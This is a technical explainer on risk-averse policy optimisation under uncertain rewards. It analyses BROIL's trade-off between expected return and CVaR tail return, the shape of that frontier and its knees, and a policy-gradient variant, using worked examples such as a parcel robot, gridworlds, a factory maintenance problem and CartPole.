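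where $q_\alpha$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) gives this coefficient in closed form, using β for the tail share. It is 1.755 at α = 0.9, 2.063 at 0.95 and 2.665 at 0.99. Substituting it into the soft-robust objective gives

$$\lambda m + (1-\lambda)(m - k s) = m - (1-\lambda)\,k\,s.$$

So λ and α affect the policy only through the product (1 − λ)k. Setting λ = 0.5 at α = 0.95 produces the same policy as λ ≈ 0.61 at α = 0.99 or λ ≈ 0.41 at α = 0.9. Raising α stretches the tail axis and lets the planner reach more cautious policies at λ = 0, but it doesn't change the order of policies along the frontier.

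Finance has a more general version of this result. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) notes that when returns follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal, minimising CVaR for a given mean is the same as minimising variance, whatever α is. An investor who replaces variance with CVaR gets a different frontier only if returns are asymmetric or their tails don't fit an elliptical distribution.

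In both cases, the policies' return distributions have the same shape and differ only in mean and spread. The standard deviation of return over the two hypotheses is 15 for Through, 3.6 for Edge and 0 for Detour, and at α = 0.9 each route's tail return is its mean minus exactly 3 standard deviations. Through's tail return is −40, whereas a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a tail return of about −21.

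Reward posteriors often don't have this shape. The gamma distribution in Brown and colleagues' factory problem is deliberately skewed, and a policy that never repairs the machine is much more exposed to that skew than one that always does. In their experiment with demonstrations, they fixed the length of the reward weight vector, which rules out a normal posterior. In such problems, results need to report both λ and α, because a frontier at one α can't replace a frontier at another.

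Two settings can also collapse into one because of how they enter the objective. Cai, Mao and Song (2026), in *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management*, study a fund manager who receives a share b of any return above a target and pays a share c of any shortfall. When b is larger than c, the best portfolio depends on these rates only through

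$$\kappa = \frac{b - c}{1 - b},$$

which acts as an extra weight on losses beyond the target. A 20% bonus with a 10% penalty gives κ = 0.125, and so does a bonus of about 11.1% with no penalty. The reduction works because CVaR scales with its input: doubling every loss doubles the CVaR, so the planner can divide the objective by a constant without changing the best portfolio.

### Values of α at which a setting stops working

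Javed and colleagues report that they needed α above 0.8 to get behaviour different from maximising expected reward. At or below 0.8, λ had little or no effect. They present this as an empirical finding but don't name the task they observed it on.

λ has no effect only when the policy with the highest mean return also has the highest tail return. In the parcel example, that happens only for α below 0.05. The cutoff depends on how likely the bad hypotheses are and how much they reduce the return.

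Javed and colleagues use a version of CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole while moving along a track. In their version, the reward at each step is the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number b, which takes one of seven equally spaced values from −1 to 0.2. If these values are equally likely and we ignore the pole, staying one unit to the left of centre earns 0.4 per step on average and −0.2 under the worst hypothesis. Staying in the centre earns 0 under every hypothesis.

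At α = 0.8, the worst fifth contains all of the worst hypothesis and part of the second worst. The left side earns 0 under the second worst, so the tail return of staying left is about −0.14 per step, and an exact planner would stay in the centre for any λ below about 0.26. λ would stop having an effect only if α were below 4/7 (about 0.57). The normal formula also gives no reason to expect a cutoff at 0.8, since k is still 1.40 there, about two thirds of its value at 0.95.

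The finding must therefore come from a different task, or from the training process, which only approximates the best policy. It is a good reason to check whether λ has any effect at the chosen α, but 0.8 shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

At the high end of its range, α stops having an effect. With N equally likely hypotheses, any α of 1 − 1/N or more leaves only the worst one in the tail. Javed and colleagues reduced the posterior to 20 sampled reward functions and set α to 0.95 in their TrashBot task, where a simulated robot picks up litter. The worst 5% of 20 is one reward function, so tail return was the worst-case return over the list. The same is true of CartPole, with seven hypotheses and the same α. Brown and colleagues had 2,000 samples, so at α = 0.95 their tail return was an average over the worst 100 reward functions.

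### The scale of an inferred reward

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best for it. Demonstrations don't determine the scale either, because in the demonstrator model behind Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, doubling every reward has the same effect on the action probabilities as doubling the confidence parameter β. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data whether a demonstrator has more at stake or is more careful, and they fix the scale by convention. Brown and colleagues rescale each sampled vector of reward weights to have an L2 norm of 1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1.

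The scale of one reward hypothesis relative to another matters because expected return and tail return both combine returns from different hypotheses. Rescaling all hypotheses by the same factor changes both in proportion, so the exchange rates between them stay the same. The choice of scale is also harmless when there is only one reward function.

Suppose we halve all the returns in the parcel example under the hypothesis that the grass hides holes. If there are holes, Detour is still better than Edge and Edge is still better than Through, and the ratios between the gaps are the same as before. The frontier looks quite different:

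| Route | Expected return, original | Tail return, original | Expected return, halved | Tail return, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 5 | −40 | 7 | −20 |
| Edge | 4.8 | −6 | 5.1 | −3 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 2 |

The exchange rate from Through to Edge rises from 0.006 to 0.11, and the rate from Edge to Detour rises from 0.08 to 0.26. At λ = 0.95 the planner now chooses Through instead of Edge, although the robot's knowledge and everyone's preferences under each hypothesis are the same as before.

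One could argue that −40 is right in this example because it reflects the cost of a broken axle. That argument works when someone has written the rewards in real units, such as money or repair time, but not when the rewards are inferred from demonstrations, because their relative scale then comes from the choice of norm.

Javed and colleagues mention the L2 norm in describing one of their robot tasks, but their appendix uses the L1 norm, which makes the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. With two features, a hypothesis that puts weight on only one of them is the same under both norms, but a hypothesis that puts equal weight on both has weights of 0.71 under L2 and 0.5 under L1. Switching from L2 to L1 therefore shrinks the second hypothesis by about 30% relative to the first, much like the halving above. With three features, the largest reduction is about 42%.

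The zero point is also arbitrary. Adding 12 to every route's return if there are holes doesn't change which route is better in that case. The means all rise by 1.2, so their differences stay the same. But Edge now returns 6 under both hypotheses, while Detour returns 4 on harmless grass and 16 if there are holes. At α = 0.9 Edge has a tail return of 6 and Detour only 4, so Edge dominates the route that used to be the most cautious choice. Holes are now the better case for Detour, so its tail contains harmless grass. BROIL's second measure of performance remedies this problem, but not the problem of scale.

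### Return or baseline regret

Baseline regret subtracts the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis, which cancels any constant added to that hypothesis. (It doesn't cancel a change of scale.) If the reward is a weighted sum of features, baseline regret under hypothesis i is

$$w_i \cdot (\mu_\pi - \mu_E),$$

where $w_i$ contains the reward weights and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ are the discounted numbers of times that the policy and the demonstrator encounter each feature. If they encounter a feature equally often, as Javed and colleagues point out, uncertainty about its weight contributes nothing. Uncertainty counts only where the policy departs from the demonstrator, so unfamiliar territory looks riskier. The policy can still improve on the demonstrator where the posterior is confident that something is good or bad.

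Brown and colleagues compared the two measures in a small gridworld with red cells, white cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent can move in four directions and doesn't know the reward for either colour. It sees one demonstration, which suggests that white is better than red and that reaching the exit is good. The demonstrator never visits the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out runs through red cells. The demonstration doesn't show whether red is slightly worse than white or much worse. Brown and colleagues used their 2,000 posterior samples with α = 0.95.

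At λ = 1 both measures give the same policy, which takes the shortcut through the red cells. As λ falls, the agent using baseline regret increasingly avoids red cells, and at λ = 0 it avoids them completely. The agent using plain return still takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right at λ = 0.

It may seem odd that a policy designed for the worst 5% of cases would enter the cells it knows least about. The reason is that white may be expensive too. Suppose the way around takes five white cells and the shortcut takes two white cells and one red. The demonstrator crossed five white cells. There are two hypotheses, and discounting is ignored:

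| | White costs 10, red costs 11 | White costs 1, red costs 8 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, way around | −50 | −5 | −50 |
| Return, shortcut | −31 | −10 | −31 |
| Baseline regret, way around | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline regret, shortcut | +19 | −5 | −5 |

When paths are measured by return, the bad case for either one is that white cells carry a large penalty, and the shortcut is then better because it is shorter. Under baseline regret, the bad case is that red cells are much worse than white ones, so the agent goes around them. A large penalty on white cells isn't bad by this measure because the demonstrator incurred it too.

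The two frontiers meet at the risk-neutral end but lead to different kinds of caution at the risk-averse end. Plain return suits an owner who will bear the full loss whatever the demonstrator would have done, while baseline regret suits one who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than current practice. But baseline regret assumes that the demonstrator is a sensible reference point and that one can estimate how often the demonstrator meets each feature, here from a single demonstration.

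The return-based policy at λ = 0 also departs from the demonstration in one state the demonstrator did visit. Brown and colleagues attribute this to β = 10, which allows for the demonstrator occasionally making mistakes. With a large β, the policy matches every demonstrated action. The cautious end of the frontier therefore depends on how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be, as well as on λ and α.

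Brown and colleagues compared these policies with two older methods. One was LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning), a maximin method that Syed, Bowling and Schapire introduced in 2008. It maximises the agent's return relative to the demonstrator's under the worst reward function in a fixed set. Brown and colleagues used the set of all weight vectors with an L1 norm of at most 1, which includes reward functions that contradict the demonstration. Because the weights can have either sign, the worst case penalises the agent for encountering a feature either more or less often than the demonstrator did, so the agent minimises the largest such difference. It avoids red, but it also tries to cross white cells exactly as often as the demonstrator did, so it acts partly at random and doesn't always leave quickly.

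The other method was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also matches the demonstrator's feature counts but otherwise keeps the agent's behaviour as random as possible. It doesn't account for risk. The resulting agent sometimes cuts through red and sometimes moves away from the exit.

BROIL's frontier for baseline regret dominates both older methods, with higher expected performance and a better tail. This is to be expected because Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same posterior and the same two measures that BROIL optimises, and no policy can score better on an objective than its exact solution. They reasonably chose this comparison to avoid committing to one true reward function. It shows how much worse the older methods do if the posterior is right, but not whether BROIL would do better under the demonstrator's actual reward function.

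### A smooth substitute for CVaR

CVaR divides hypotheses sharply into those inside the tail and those outside. With equally likely hypotheses, improving a policy's return under one just inside the tail raises CVaR, and improving it under one just outside does nothing. This makes CVaR awkward for methods that improve a policy in small steps. The entropic risk measure avoids the sharp edge. For a random return X, it is

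$$\mathrm{ERM}_\eta[X] = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta X}\big],$$

where η > 0 sets the degree of caution. (Javed and colleagues call this parameter α, but it isn't a tail share.) As η approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean, and as η grows without limit, it approaches the worst case. An improvement under hypothesis i counts in proportion to $p_i e^{-\eta \rho_i}$, where $p_i$ is its probability and $\rho_i$ is the policy's return under it. Every hypothesis therefore counts for something, and those with low returns count for more. Brown and colleagues note that their approach also works with this measure, although the linear program becomes a more general convex problem.

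If returns are normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the entropic measure is $m - \eta s^2/2$. Varying $\eta$ then gives the same policies as varying a penalty on the standard deviation, so all these settings move a policy along the same frontier.

The drawback is that η has meaning only relative to the scale of the returns. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) study risk from chance with a known reward in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. They say that the entropic measure's parameter is hard to set in practice and that the measure isn't positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying returns by 10 doesn't multiply the measure by 10. For the parcel robot, maximising the entropic measure alone selects Through for η below about 0.0018, Edge up to about 0.092, and Detour above that. If we express the same returns in units a tenth as large, so that 10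 becomes 100, both thresholds fall to a tenth of their value. With CVaR, α and λ would have the same effect as before. Javed and colleagues used η = 0.001 on CartPole and η = 1 on TrashBot, but a reader can't tell from these values which robot was more cautious.

One way around this is to sweep η and judge the resulting policies by a more familiar measure. Marthe and colleagues prove that the best policy is constant over intervals of η, so a sweep produces only a finite set of policies. In a randomly generated environment, each change almost always affects a single action in one state at one time step. They use this set to find good policies for CVaR, relying on a bound that holds for any distribution. For a tail share τ,

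$$\mathrm{CVaR} \;\ge\; \mathrm{ERM}_\eta - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\tau}$$

for every η. Their reason for the indirect route is that CVaR over chance outcomes is hard to optimise, while the entropic measure can be optimised one step at a time. Under reward uncertainty this reason is weaker, because BROIL's linear program already optimises CVaR exactly in small environments.

The main reason to use the entropic measure is therefore its smoothness, and so far the practical gain looks small. Javed and colleagues tried it because their CVaR objective sometimes made training unstable at λ near 0, and they got similar results. On TrashBot, the best λ was 0.7 with the entropic measure and 0.8 with CVaR. In a navigation task with a region of uncertain cost, the entropic agent cut through the edge of the region at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, while the CVaR agent avoided the region entirely at those values.

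## What shape does the frontier have, and where do knees appear?

As long as policies may randomise, the exact frontier slopes downwards and never becomes less steep as tail return increases, so each extra unit of tail return requires giving up at least as much expected return as the one before. For example, the parcel robot gives up 0.006 of expected return per unit of tail return when it moves from Through to Edge, and 0.08 per unit from Edge to Detour. The pattern holds for any list of reward hypotheses, provided the transition probabilities are known.

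### Why the exchange rate never improves

If a fair coin toss before each run decides which of any two policies to follow, the occupancies of this mixture are the average of the two policies' occupancies. The averaged occupancies satisfy the flow constraints because both policies' occupancies do, so some memoryless policy has exactly these occupancies. The return under each hypothesis is a weighted sum of occupancies, so the mixture's return under each hypothesis is halfway between the two policies' returns. Its mean return is therefore halfway between their mean returns.

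Its tail return is at least halfway between their tail returns. To see why, take α = 0.9 and look at the worst tenth of hypotheses for the mixture. Over that particular tenth, the first policy averages no less than its own tail return, because its tail return is its average over the worst tenth it could possibly face. The same goes for the second policy. The mixture's average over that tenth is halfway between the two, so it can't be lower than halfway between the tail returns. With a biased coin that picks the first policy with probability θ, the result is

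$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\theta X_1 + (1-\theta)X_2] \;\ge\; \theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X_1] + (1-\theta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X_2],$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two policies' returns under a random hypothesis. A function with this property is called concave.

On the plot, then, every mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between them or to the right of it. The frontier can't pass below a line that joins two of its points, so it can't become less steep from left to right.

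A mixture lies on the line when the same hypotheses are bad for both policies. Through and Edge both do worst if the grass hides holes, so mixing them only averages their results. A mixture lies to the right of the line when different hypotheses are bad for each policy. In the two-button machine, with both hypotheses equally likely and α = 0.5, each button alone has a tail return of 0 per press, while choosing between them by coin toss gives 0.5. All three policies have the same mean, so the coin toss improves the tail return without lowering the mean.

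The argument depends on averaging over runs before taking the tail. Suppose one route always returns 4 and another always returns 5. A robot that picks between them by coin toss averages 4.5 under every hypothesis, so its tail return is 4.5. But the worst tenth of its individual trips all return 4. If a planner measures the tail over trips, randomising can put a policy below the line joining the two policies it mixes.

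Known transitions matter too, because otherwise the same policy has different occupancies under different hypotheses, and there may be no memoryless policy that matches the average. Grand-Clément gives an example equivalent to a robot facing two doors. Under one model of the world only the first door opens, for a return of 1, and under the other only the second opens, for a return of 4. Each failed attempt halves any later return. A robot that tries the second door and then the first gets 0.5 under one model and 4 under the other. A memoryless robot that gets 0.5 under the first model gets only 3.2 under the second, because it can't remember which door it has already tried. He proves that policies with memory always have a convex set of attainable returns, meaning that any mixture of attainable returns is itself attainable, but the planner then has to search over policies with memory.

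### Segments, corners and smooth curves

With a finite list of hypotheses, BROIL's program is linear, so the frontier is a chain of finitely many straight segments that meet at corners. Each corner is optimal for a range of λ, while the points on a segment are all tied for optimal at a single λ.

Grand-Clément proves that if one plots each policy's returns with one axis per hypothesis, the attainable points form a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners all come from deterministic policies. But on the plot of mean against tail return, a corner can also come from a randomised policy, because CVaR has its own kinks wherever a hypothesis enters or leaves the tail. The best policy may be the one that earns equal returns under two hypotheses at that threshold, as the fair coin toss does in the two-button machine.

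The planner's best score as a function of λ has the same structure, and Xu and Mannor describe it as continuous and piecewise linear. For the parcel robot, the best score is 4 for λ up to 0.926, then 10.8λ − 6 up to 0.994, then 45λ − 40. Each piece corresponds to the policy at one corner, and its slope is that policy's mean return minus its tail return. The slopes are 0 for Detour, 10.8 for Edge and 45 for Through.

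Brown and colleagues used 2,000 hypotheses, enough to produce many corners too slight to see. Because every corner is a small kink, a kink alone is not enough to count as a knee.

Risk measures based on variance give curved frontiers instead of straight segments. He and Yang (2026), in *Pareto frontier of portfolio investment under volatility uncertainty and short-sale constraints market*, study an investor who knows a portfolio's variance only to within a range. The investor trades off the lowest possible variance against the highest, subject to a minimum expected return. Both variances are to be minimized, so the frontier is flipped, but it again bends only one way. They prove that it is a continuous convex curve and that each weighting of the two variances has exactly one optimal portfolio, because the objective is strictly convex.

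Suppose the parcel robot maximises its mean return minus c times the variance of its return over the two hypotheses. At c = 0.062 it takes Edge on about half its trips and Detour on the rest, and at c = 0.041 it takes Edge on three quarters. The mixture changes gradually, whereas under CVaR the robot switches from Detour to Edge all at once at λ = 0.926. But from c = 0.031 down to c = 0.0024 it always takes Edge, so Edge is still a corner of the frontier even though using variance has removed the straight segments.

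CVaR can also produce a curved frontier if there are infinitely many hypotheses. For a normal posterior, tail return is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the frontier is usually curved. A planner using samples from such a posterior approximates the curve with short line segments.

### What counts as a knee

Knees are usually described in words; there is no generally accepted formula, and the common ones can disagree. In *Finding knees in multi-objective optimization*, Branke, Deb and colleagues (2004) argue that the most interesting undominated solutions are those where a small improvement in one objective would cause a large deterioration in at least one other. They modified an evolutionary search algorithm to concentrate on such regions, so that decision makers would not have to choose among a huge number of solutions. Deb and Gupta (2011), in *Understanding knee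 points in bicriteria problems*, say that a knee, if there is one, is almost always the preferred solution, though whether it should be is a question about how people choose.

The measure closest to the verbal description compares the exchange rates on the two sides of a corner. At Edge, the rate rises from 0.0059 to 0.08, or about 14-fold. This ratio doesn't depend on the units of either axis. It can mislead when both rates are tiny, because a hundredfold rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 may not matter.

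Das (1999), in *On characterizing the “knee” of the Pareto curve based on Normal-Boundary Intersection*, instead takes the point of "maximum bulge", the one farthest from the line that joins the two ends of the frontier. To calculate this distance for the parcel robot, first rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1 between the ends. Through is then at (0, 1) and Detour at (1, 0). Edge has covered 34 of the 44 units of tail return and kept 0.8 of the 1 unit of mean, so it is at (0.77, 0.8). Its distance from the line is

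$$\frac{0.773 + 0.8 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.41.$$

The largest possible distance is 0.71, for an unattainable policy with Through's mean and Detour's tail return.

*A Theoretical and Algorithmic Characterization of Bulge Knees* (2015) connects the bulge knee with weighted sums. With two measures, the farthest point from the line is the last one that a parallel line touches as it moves outwards. The slope of that line corresponds to the λ at which the two ends tie, which is 44/45 for the parcel robot. The distance method therefore selects the policy that the linear program returns at that λ. This also explains why, as Das says, his knee doesn't depend on the scales of the objectives, since stretching an axis leaves parallel lines parallel. Rescaling a single reward hypothesis can have an effect, however. Halving the returns under the holes hypothesis shrank the 14-fold jump at Edge to 2.3-fold.

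A third definition uses curvature. *HMAMP* (2024), a method for designing antimicrobial peptides, takes it from calculus:

$$\kappa = \frac{|x'y'' - y'x''|}{(x'^2 + y'^2)^{3/2}},$$

where x and y are the coordinates of a point moving along the frontier, and the primes denote first and second derivatives. On a chain of segments this formula gives zero along every segment and has no finite value at any corner, so one has to substitute something like the angle through which the frontier turns. That angle depends heavily on the axes. In the original units the frontier turns by only 4° at Edge, because the tail axis is so much longer than the mean axis. After rescaling, it turns by 60°.

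Some authors treat these definitions as equivalent. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) describes the knee as the point of greatest curvature but calculates it as the point farthest from the line between the frontier's ends. A quarter circle of radius 1 has the same curvature everywhere, so it has no knee by the first definition, but the distance method picks its midpoint, which is 0.29 from the line. The distance method will return a knee on any frontier that isn't a straight line or a point.

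The distance method is also sensitive to the choice of end points. Suppose the parcel robot has a fourth route, Gamble, which returns 55 if the grass is harmless and −440 if there are holes. Its mean is 5.5, the highest of the four, so it becomes the new risk-neutral end point, although it is optimal only for λ above 0.9987.

| Measure | Edge, without Gamble | Edge, with Gamble | Through, with Gamble |
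|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the exchange rate | 14-fold | 14-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Distance from the line between the ends | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Turn on rescaled axes | 60° | 27° | 40° |

The distance and angle measures now place the knee at Through, which used to be the most reckless end of the frontier, instead of at Edge, even though Edge and its neighbours haven't changed. The exchange-rate ratio still identifies Edge because it depends only on the segments that meet there. Errors at the cautious end also affect the distance measure. If the robot has the second detour, with a mean of 4.18, that detour is the true cautious end, and measuring from it gives Edge a distance of 0.37. A solver without a tie-break may return the first detour instead, which gives 0.41.

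### When a knee appears

A knee needs a hedge that is cheap compared with the next one. The move from Through to Edge gives up 4 if the grass is harmless and gains 34 if it hides holes. The move from Edge to Detour gives up 2 and gains 10. In general, suppose a hedge costs c if the bad hypothesis is false and gains g if it is true, and let p be that hypothesis's probability. If the bad hypothesis fills the whole tail, tail return rises by g and the mean falls by (1 − p)c − pg. The exchange rate is therefore

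$$(1-p)\,\frac{c}{g} - p.$$

The ratio c/g less than doubles, from 0.118 for the first move to 0.2 for the second, but the exchange rate rises 14-fold because subtracting p = 0.1 almost cancels the first move's loss. Moving to Edge therefore lowers expected return only slightly, and it also improves the tail.

This makes the sharpness of the knee very sensitive to the probability. If holes have a probability of 10.5% instead of 10%, the exchange rate at Edge rises about 250-fold. Slightly above that, Edge has a higher mean than Through, so Through drops off the frontier and Edge becomes its risk-neutral end. At 5%, by contrast, the rate rises only 2.5-fold and Edge's normalised distance is just 0.13. Changing only the probability of holes, with α fixed at 0.9, produces every basic shape:

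| Probability of holes | Corners of the frontier | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.05% | Through | A point |
| 1.05% to 1.67% | Through, Edge | A straight line |
| 1.67% to 10.5% | Through, Edge, Detour | Two segments with a corner at Edge |
| 10.5% to 16.7% | Edge, Detour | A straight line |
| Above 16.7% | Detour | A point |

The frontier is a single point when one policy has both the highest mean and the highest tail return. This always happens when the same policy is optimal under every hypothesis, even if the hypotheses differ in other ways. It can also happen when the optimal policy depends on the hypothesis, as in the first and last rows. If holes are very unlikely, even the worst tenth consists mostly of harmless grass, so Through is best on both measures. If holes are likely enough, Detour has the highest mean as well as the highest tail return.

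The frontier is a straight line when only two policies are useful and the same hypotheses are bad for both. If different hypotheses are bad for each policy, the set of hypotheses in the tail can change as the mixture of the two changes, and each change can add a corner. A third policy that lies on or below the line leaves it unchanged.

So a rare, severe hypothesis gives a knee only if it is likely enough to affect the tail at the chosen α but not so likely that maximizing the mean already favors the hedge. There must also be a partial hedge that gives up little mean return for each unit of tail return gained, and a fuller hedge that gives up more. Without Edge, the parcel robot could still give up 1 unit of mean for 44 units of tail return, an excellent trade, but its frontier would be straight.

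### The factory experiment

Brown and colleagues designed their factory problem around a hypothesis of this kind. A factory's machines pass through four states as they age, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The starting state is equally likely to be any of the four. The cost of replacing parts is drawn from a normal distribution, and the cost of doing nothing from a gamma distribution with a low average but a tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these priors and computed the best policy for a range of λ at α = 0.99, so the tail was the worst 20 reward functions.

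At λ = 1 the policy never repairs a machine, because doing nothing costs less on average. As λ falls, the policy starts to repair some of the time. At λ = 0 it always repairs in state 4, where the possible costs of neglect are largest, and repairs with some probability in states 2 and 3. One would expect this mixing from the geometry, since the 20 worst reward functions may have high costs in different states, and a mixture of actions balances them against each other.

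Brown and colleagues report that the planner greatly improves tail return for a small loss of expected return, and that every policy with λ below 1 has a much smaller tail of bad outcomes than the risk-neutral policy. They plot the frontier but don't give its values in the text. Their description would also fit a shallow straight line, so it doesn't establish how sharply the trade-off between expected and tail return changes along the frontier.

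A one-decision version shows why giving up a little mean return can improve the tail return a lot. Suppose that doing nothing costs 1 on average, with an exponential distribution (the simplest gamma), and that replacing parts always costs 1.2. Doing nothing has a mean return of −1 and a tail return of −5.6 at α = 0.99, while replacing has −1.2 on both measures. By replacing, the factory gives up 0.2 of mean return and gains 4.4 of tail return, an exchange rate of about 0.045. At α = 0.9 the same hedge would gain only 2.1. The frontier is straight in both cases because there are only two useful policies and one uncertain cost. In the full problem each state offers its own hedge at its own exchange rate, so the frontier can bend.

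The result follows largely from the choice of priors. Brown and colleagues gave neglect a low average cost and a heavy tail, so repairs were bound to reduce tail risk at little expected cost. Xu and Mannor's machine problem has no such tail. Its running costs lie in symmetric intervals around their nominal values, with wider intervals for older machines, and the worst case is the top of every interval. On average across that frontier, each unit of worst-case cost avoided adds about 0.55 units of nominal cost, which is a substantial increase. Because that frontier also bends only one way, the first reductions add at most 0.55 per unit and the last ones at least that much.

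### Dents that no λ reaches

So far, policies could randomise. If the planner may use only deterministic policies, the step that averages two policies fails, and the attainable points are scattered. Brown and colleagues' factory has four states and two actions, so it has 16 deterministic policies that depend only on the state.

The frontier of such a set can have dents. The earlier parcel route with a mean of 4.31 and a tail return of −1 lies in one, between Edge and Detour but below the line that joins them.

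No λ selects this route. λ is the most mean return the planner will give up per unit of tail return. The planner prefers this route to Edge only if λ is above 0.098, because it gives up 0.49 of mean return for 5 units of tail return. The planner prefers it to Detour only if λ is below 0.062, because it has 0.31 more mean return but 5 units less tail return. Geometrically, maximizing a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line inwards from the top right until it touches an attainable point, and a straight line can't touch the bottom of a dent in the frontier.

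A finer grid of λ doesn't help find the policies in the dents, but setting a minimum tail return does. Dents are likely to be shallow in large environments, where changing the action in one rarely visited state changes the returns only slightly. However, ruling out randomisation can also make the best tail return unattainable, as it does in the two-button machine.

When policies may randomise and only the rewards are uncertain, weighted sums can in principle find every policy on the frontier. Xu and Mannor prove for their version of the problem that each of these policies is optimal for some λ, and Grand-Clément proves the same for returns under separate hypotheses. Grand-Clément also shows that strictly positive weights are enough if the attainable set has flat faces. However, the end of a smooth curve may be reached only at λ = 0 or 1, so He and Yang warn that weights strictly between 0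 and 1 may miss some efficient portfolios.

Even then, evenly spaced weights may not give evenly spaced points on the frontier. Das and Dennis developed the normal-boundary method to address this, and Das later based his definition of a knee on it. The method starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line between the frontier's two ends and moves outwards from each, at right angles to the line, until it meets the frontier.

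A dent can also be recognised by an exchange rate that falls from left to right. Here the rate is 0.098 from Edge to the route in the dent and 0.062 from there to Detour. An exact frontier of randomised policies can't have a dent when only the rewards are uncertain, so if a plot of such policies has one, either the planner failed to find the best policies or the measured returns are inaccurate.

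## What happens to the frontier when policies are trained by reinforcement learning?

The linear program needs a list of every state and the probability of every transition. A robot arm's states can't all be listed because its joint angles vary continuously, and usually nobody has written down how the arm responds to each torque. Engineers instead represent the policy as a neural network and improve it by trial and error. Javed and colleagues adapted BROIL's objective to this kind of training and called the result PG-BROIL, where PG stands for policy gradient. A policy gradient method runs the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than usual, adjusts the network slightly to make those actions more likely, and repeats the process with the new policy.

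Reinforcement learning only approximates the best policy for one λ, and each new λ needs another training run. This produces a few noisy points, some of which may lie below the frontier, rather than an exact chain of segments.

### One training step

PG-BROIL starts from a list of reward hypotheses with probabilities $p_i$ and repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in each run.
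2. Score the same trajectories under every hypothesis. The average score under hypothesis i is an estimate of the policy's return $v_i$.
3. Find the threshold σ that maximises the tail-return formula. The formula is piecewise linear in σ and has its kinks at the $v_i$, so it is enough to try each $v_i$ and keep the best.
4. For each action taken, compute its advantage $A_i$ under every hypothesis, meaning how much better it was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Combine the advantages into one weight:

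$$w = \sum_i p_i\,A_i\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma]\right).$$

5. Adjust the network so that actions with positive w become more likely and actions with negative w less likely.

$\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma]$ equals 1 if the hypothesis is in the tail and 0 otherwise. Every hypothesis therefore gets a factor of λ, plus (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if it is in the tail. Scoring a batch under N hypotheses takes more computation than scoring it once, but it needs no additional runs, which are often the slow part of reinforcement learning.

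Suppose the parcel robot begins training by taking each of its three routes once. Its average return is 6.67 if the grass is harmless and −14 if it hides holes. At α = 0.9 both values of σ give a tail return of −14, and using the lower one leaves only the holes hypothesis in the tail. With λ = 0.5, that hypothesis has a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 and a total weight of 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55, while harmless grass gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. These are the same effective probabilities as in the exact solution at λ = 0.5. Through is 3.33 better than the robot's average on harmless grass and 26 worse if there are holes, so its combined weight is 0.45 × 3.33 − 0.55 × 26 = −12.8. Edge gets +4.1 and Detour +8.7, so the robot will take Detour more often in the next batch. With λ = 1, the weights for Through, Edge and Detour would be +0.4, +0.2 and −0.6, and the robot would drift towards Through.

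The tie in σ exposes a weakness in the published formula. The chosen σ always equals the return under one of the hypotheses, and the formula includes all of that hypothesis's probability in the tail, even if only part of it belongs there. In the exact gradient of tail return, the tail weights add up to 1, so the hypothesis at the threshold gets only the weight left over from the worse ones. The difference is negligible with 2,000 hypotheses but can change the outcome with only a few. If the robot had picked σ = 6.67, both hypotheses would have counted as tail, each with a factor of 5.5, and the update would have pointed in the same direction as at λ = 1.

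For CartPole, Javed and colleagues built PG-BROIL on REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. For the other tasks they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one batch can change the policy, and replaced its usual advantage with w. A PPO run took 200,000 steps on their navigation task (50 rounds of 4,000) and 3.2 million on their robot arm. Tracing a curve with eleven values of λ would therefore take 2.2 million steps on the navigation task and about 35 million on the robot arm.

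### Three tasks with a given prior

In the first three experiments, Javed and colleagues wrote down the hypotheses themselves, which removes the difficulty of inferring them.

| Task | What is uncertain | Hypotheses | α | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Reward per step for each unit the cart is right of centre | −1 to 0.2 in steps of 0.2, uniform | 0.95 | −0.4 | −1 on the right; 0.2 on the left |
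| Pointmass | Reward per step in a grey region | −500 (5%), −40 (5%), 0 (20%), 40 (30%), 50 (40%) | 0.96 | +5 | −500 |
| Reacher | Reward per step in a red region | −2 (10%), 0 (10%), +2 (80%) | 0.9 | +1.4 | −2 |

In CartPole, the trained policies had better tail returns and lower expected returns as λ fell, as they should. But we can't learn much about the frontier's shape from this task. Because the reward is b times the cart's position, a policy's return under any hypothesis is b times S, the expected sum of the cart's positions over the run. If the cart spends most of its time on the left, S is negative, the mean return is 0.4|S| and the tail return is −0.2|S|. Every such policy lies on the same straight line, however well it was trained, and gives up 2 units of mean return for each unit of tail return gained. So the curve can't have a knee, and a badly trained policy on the left won't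 appear below the frontier.

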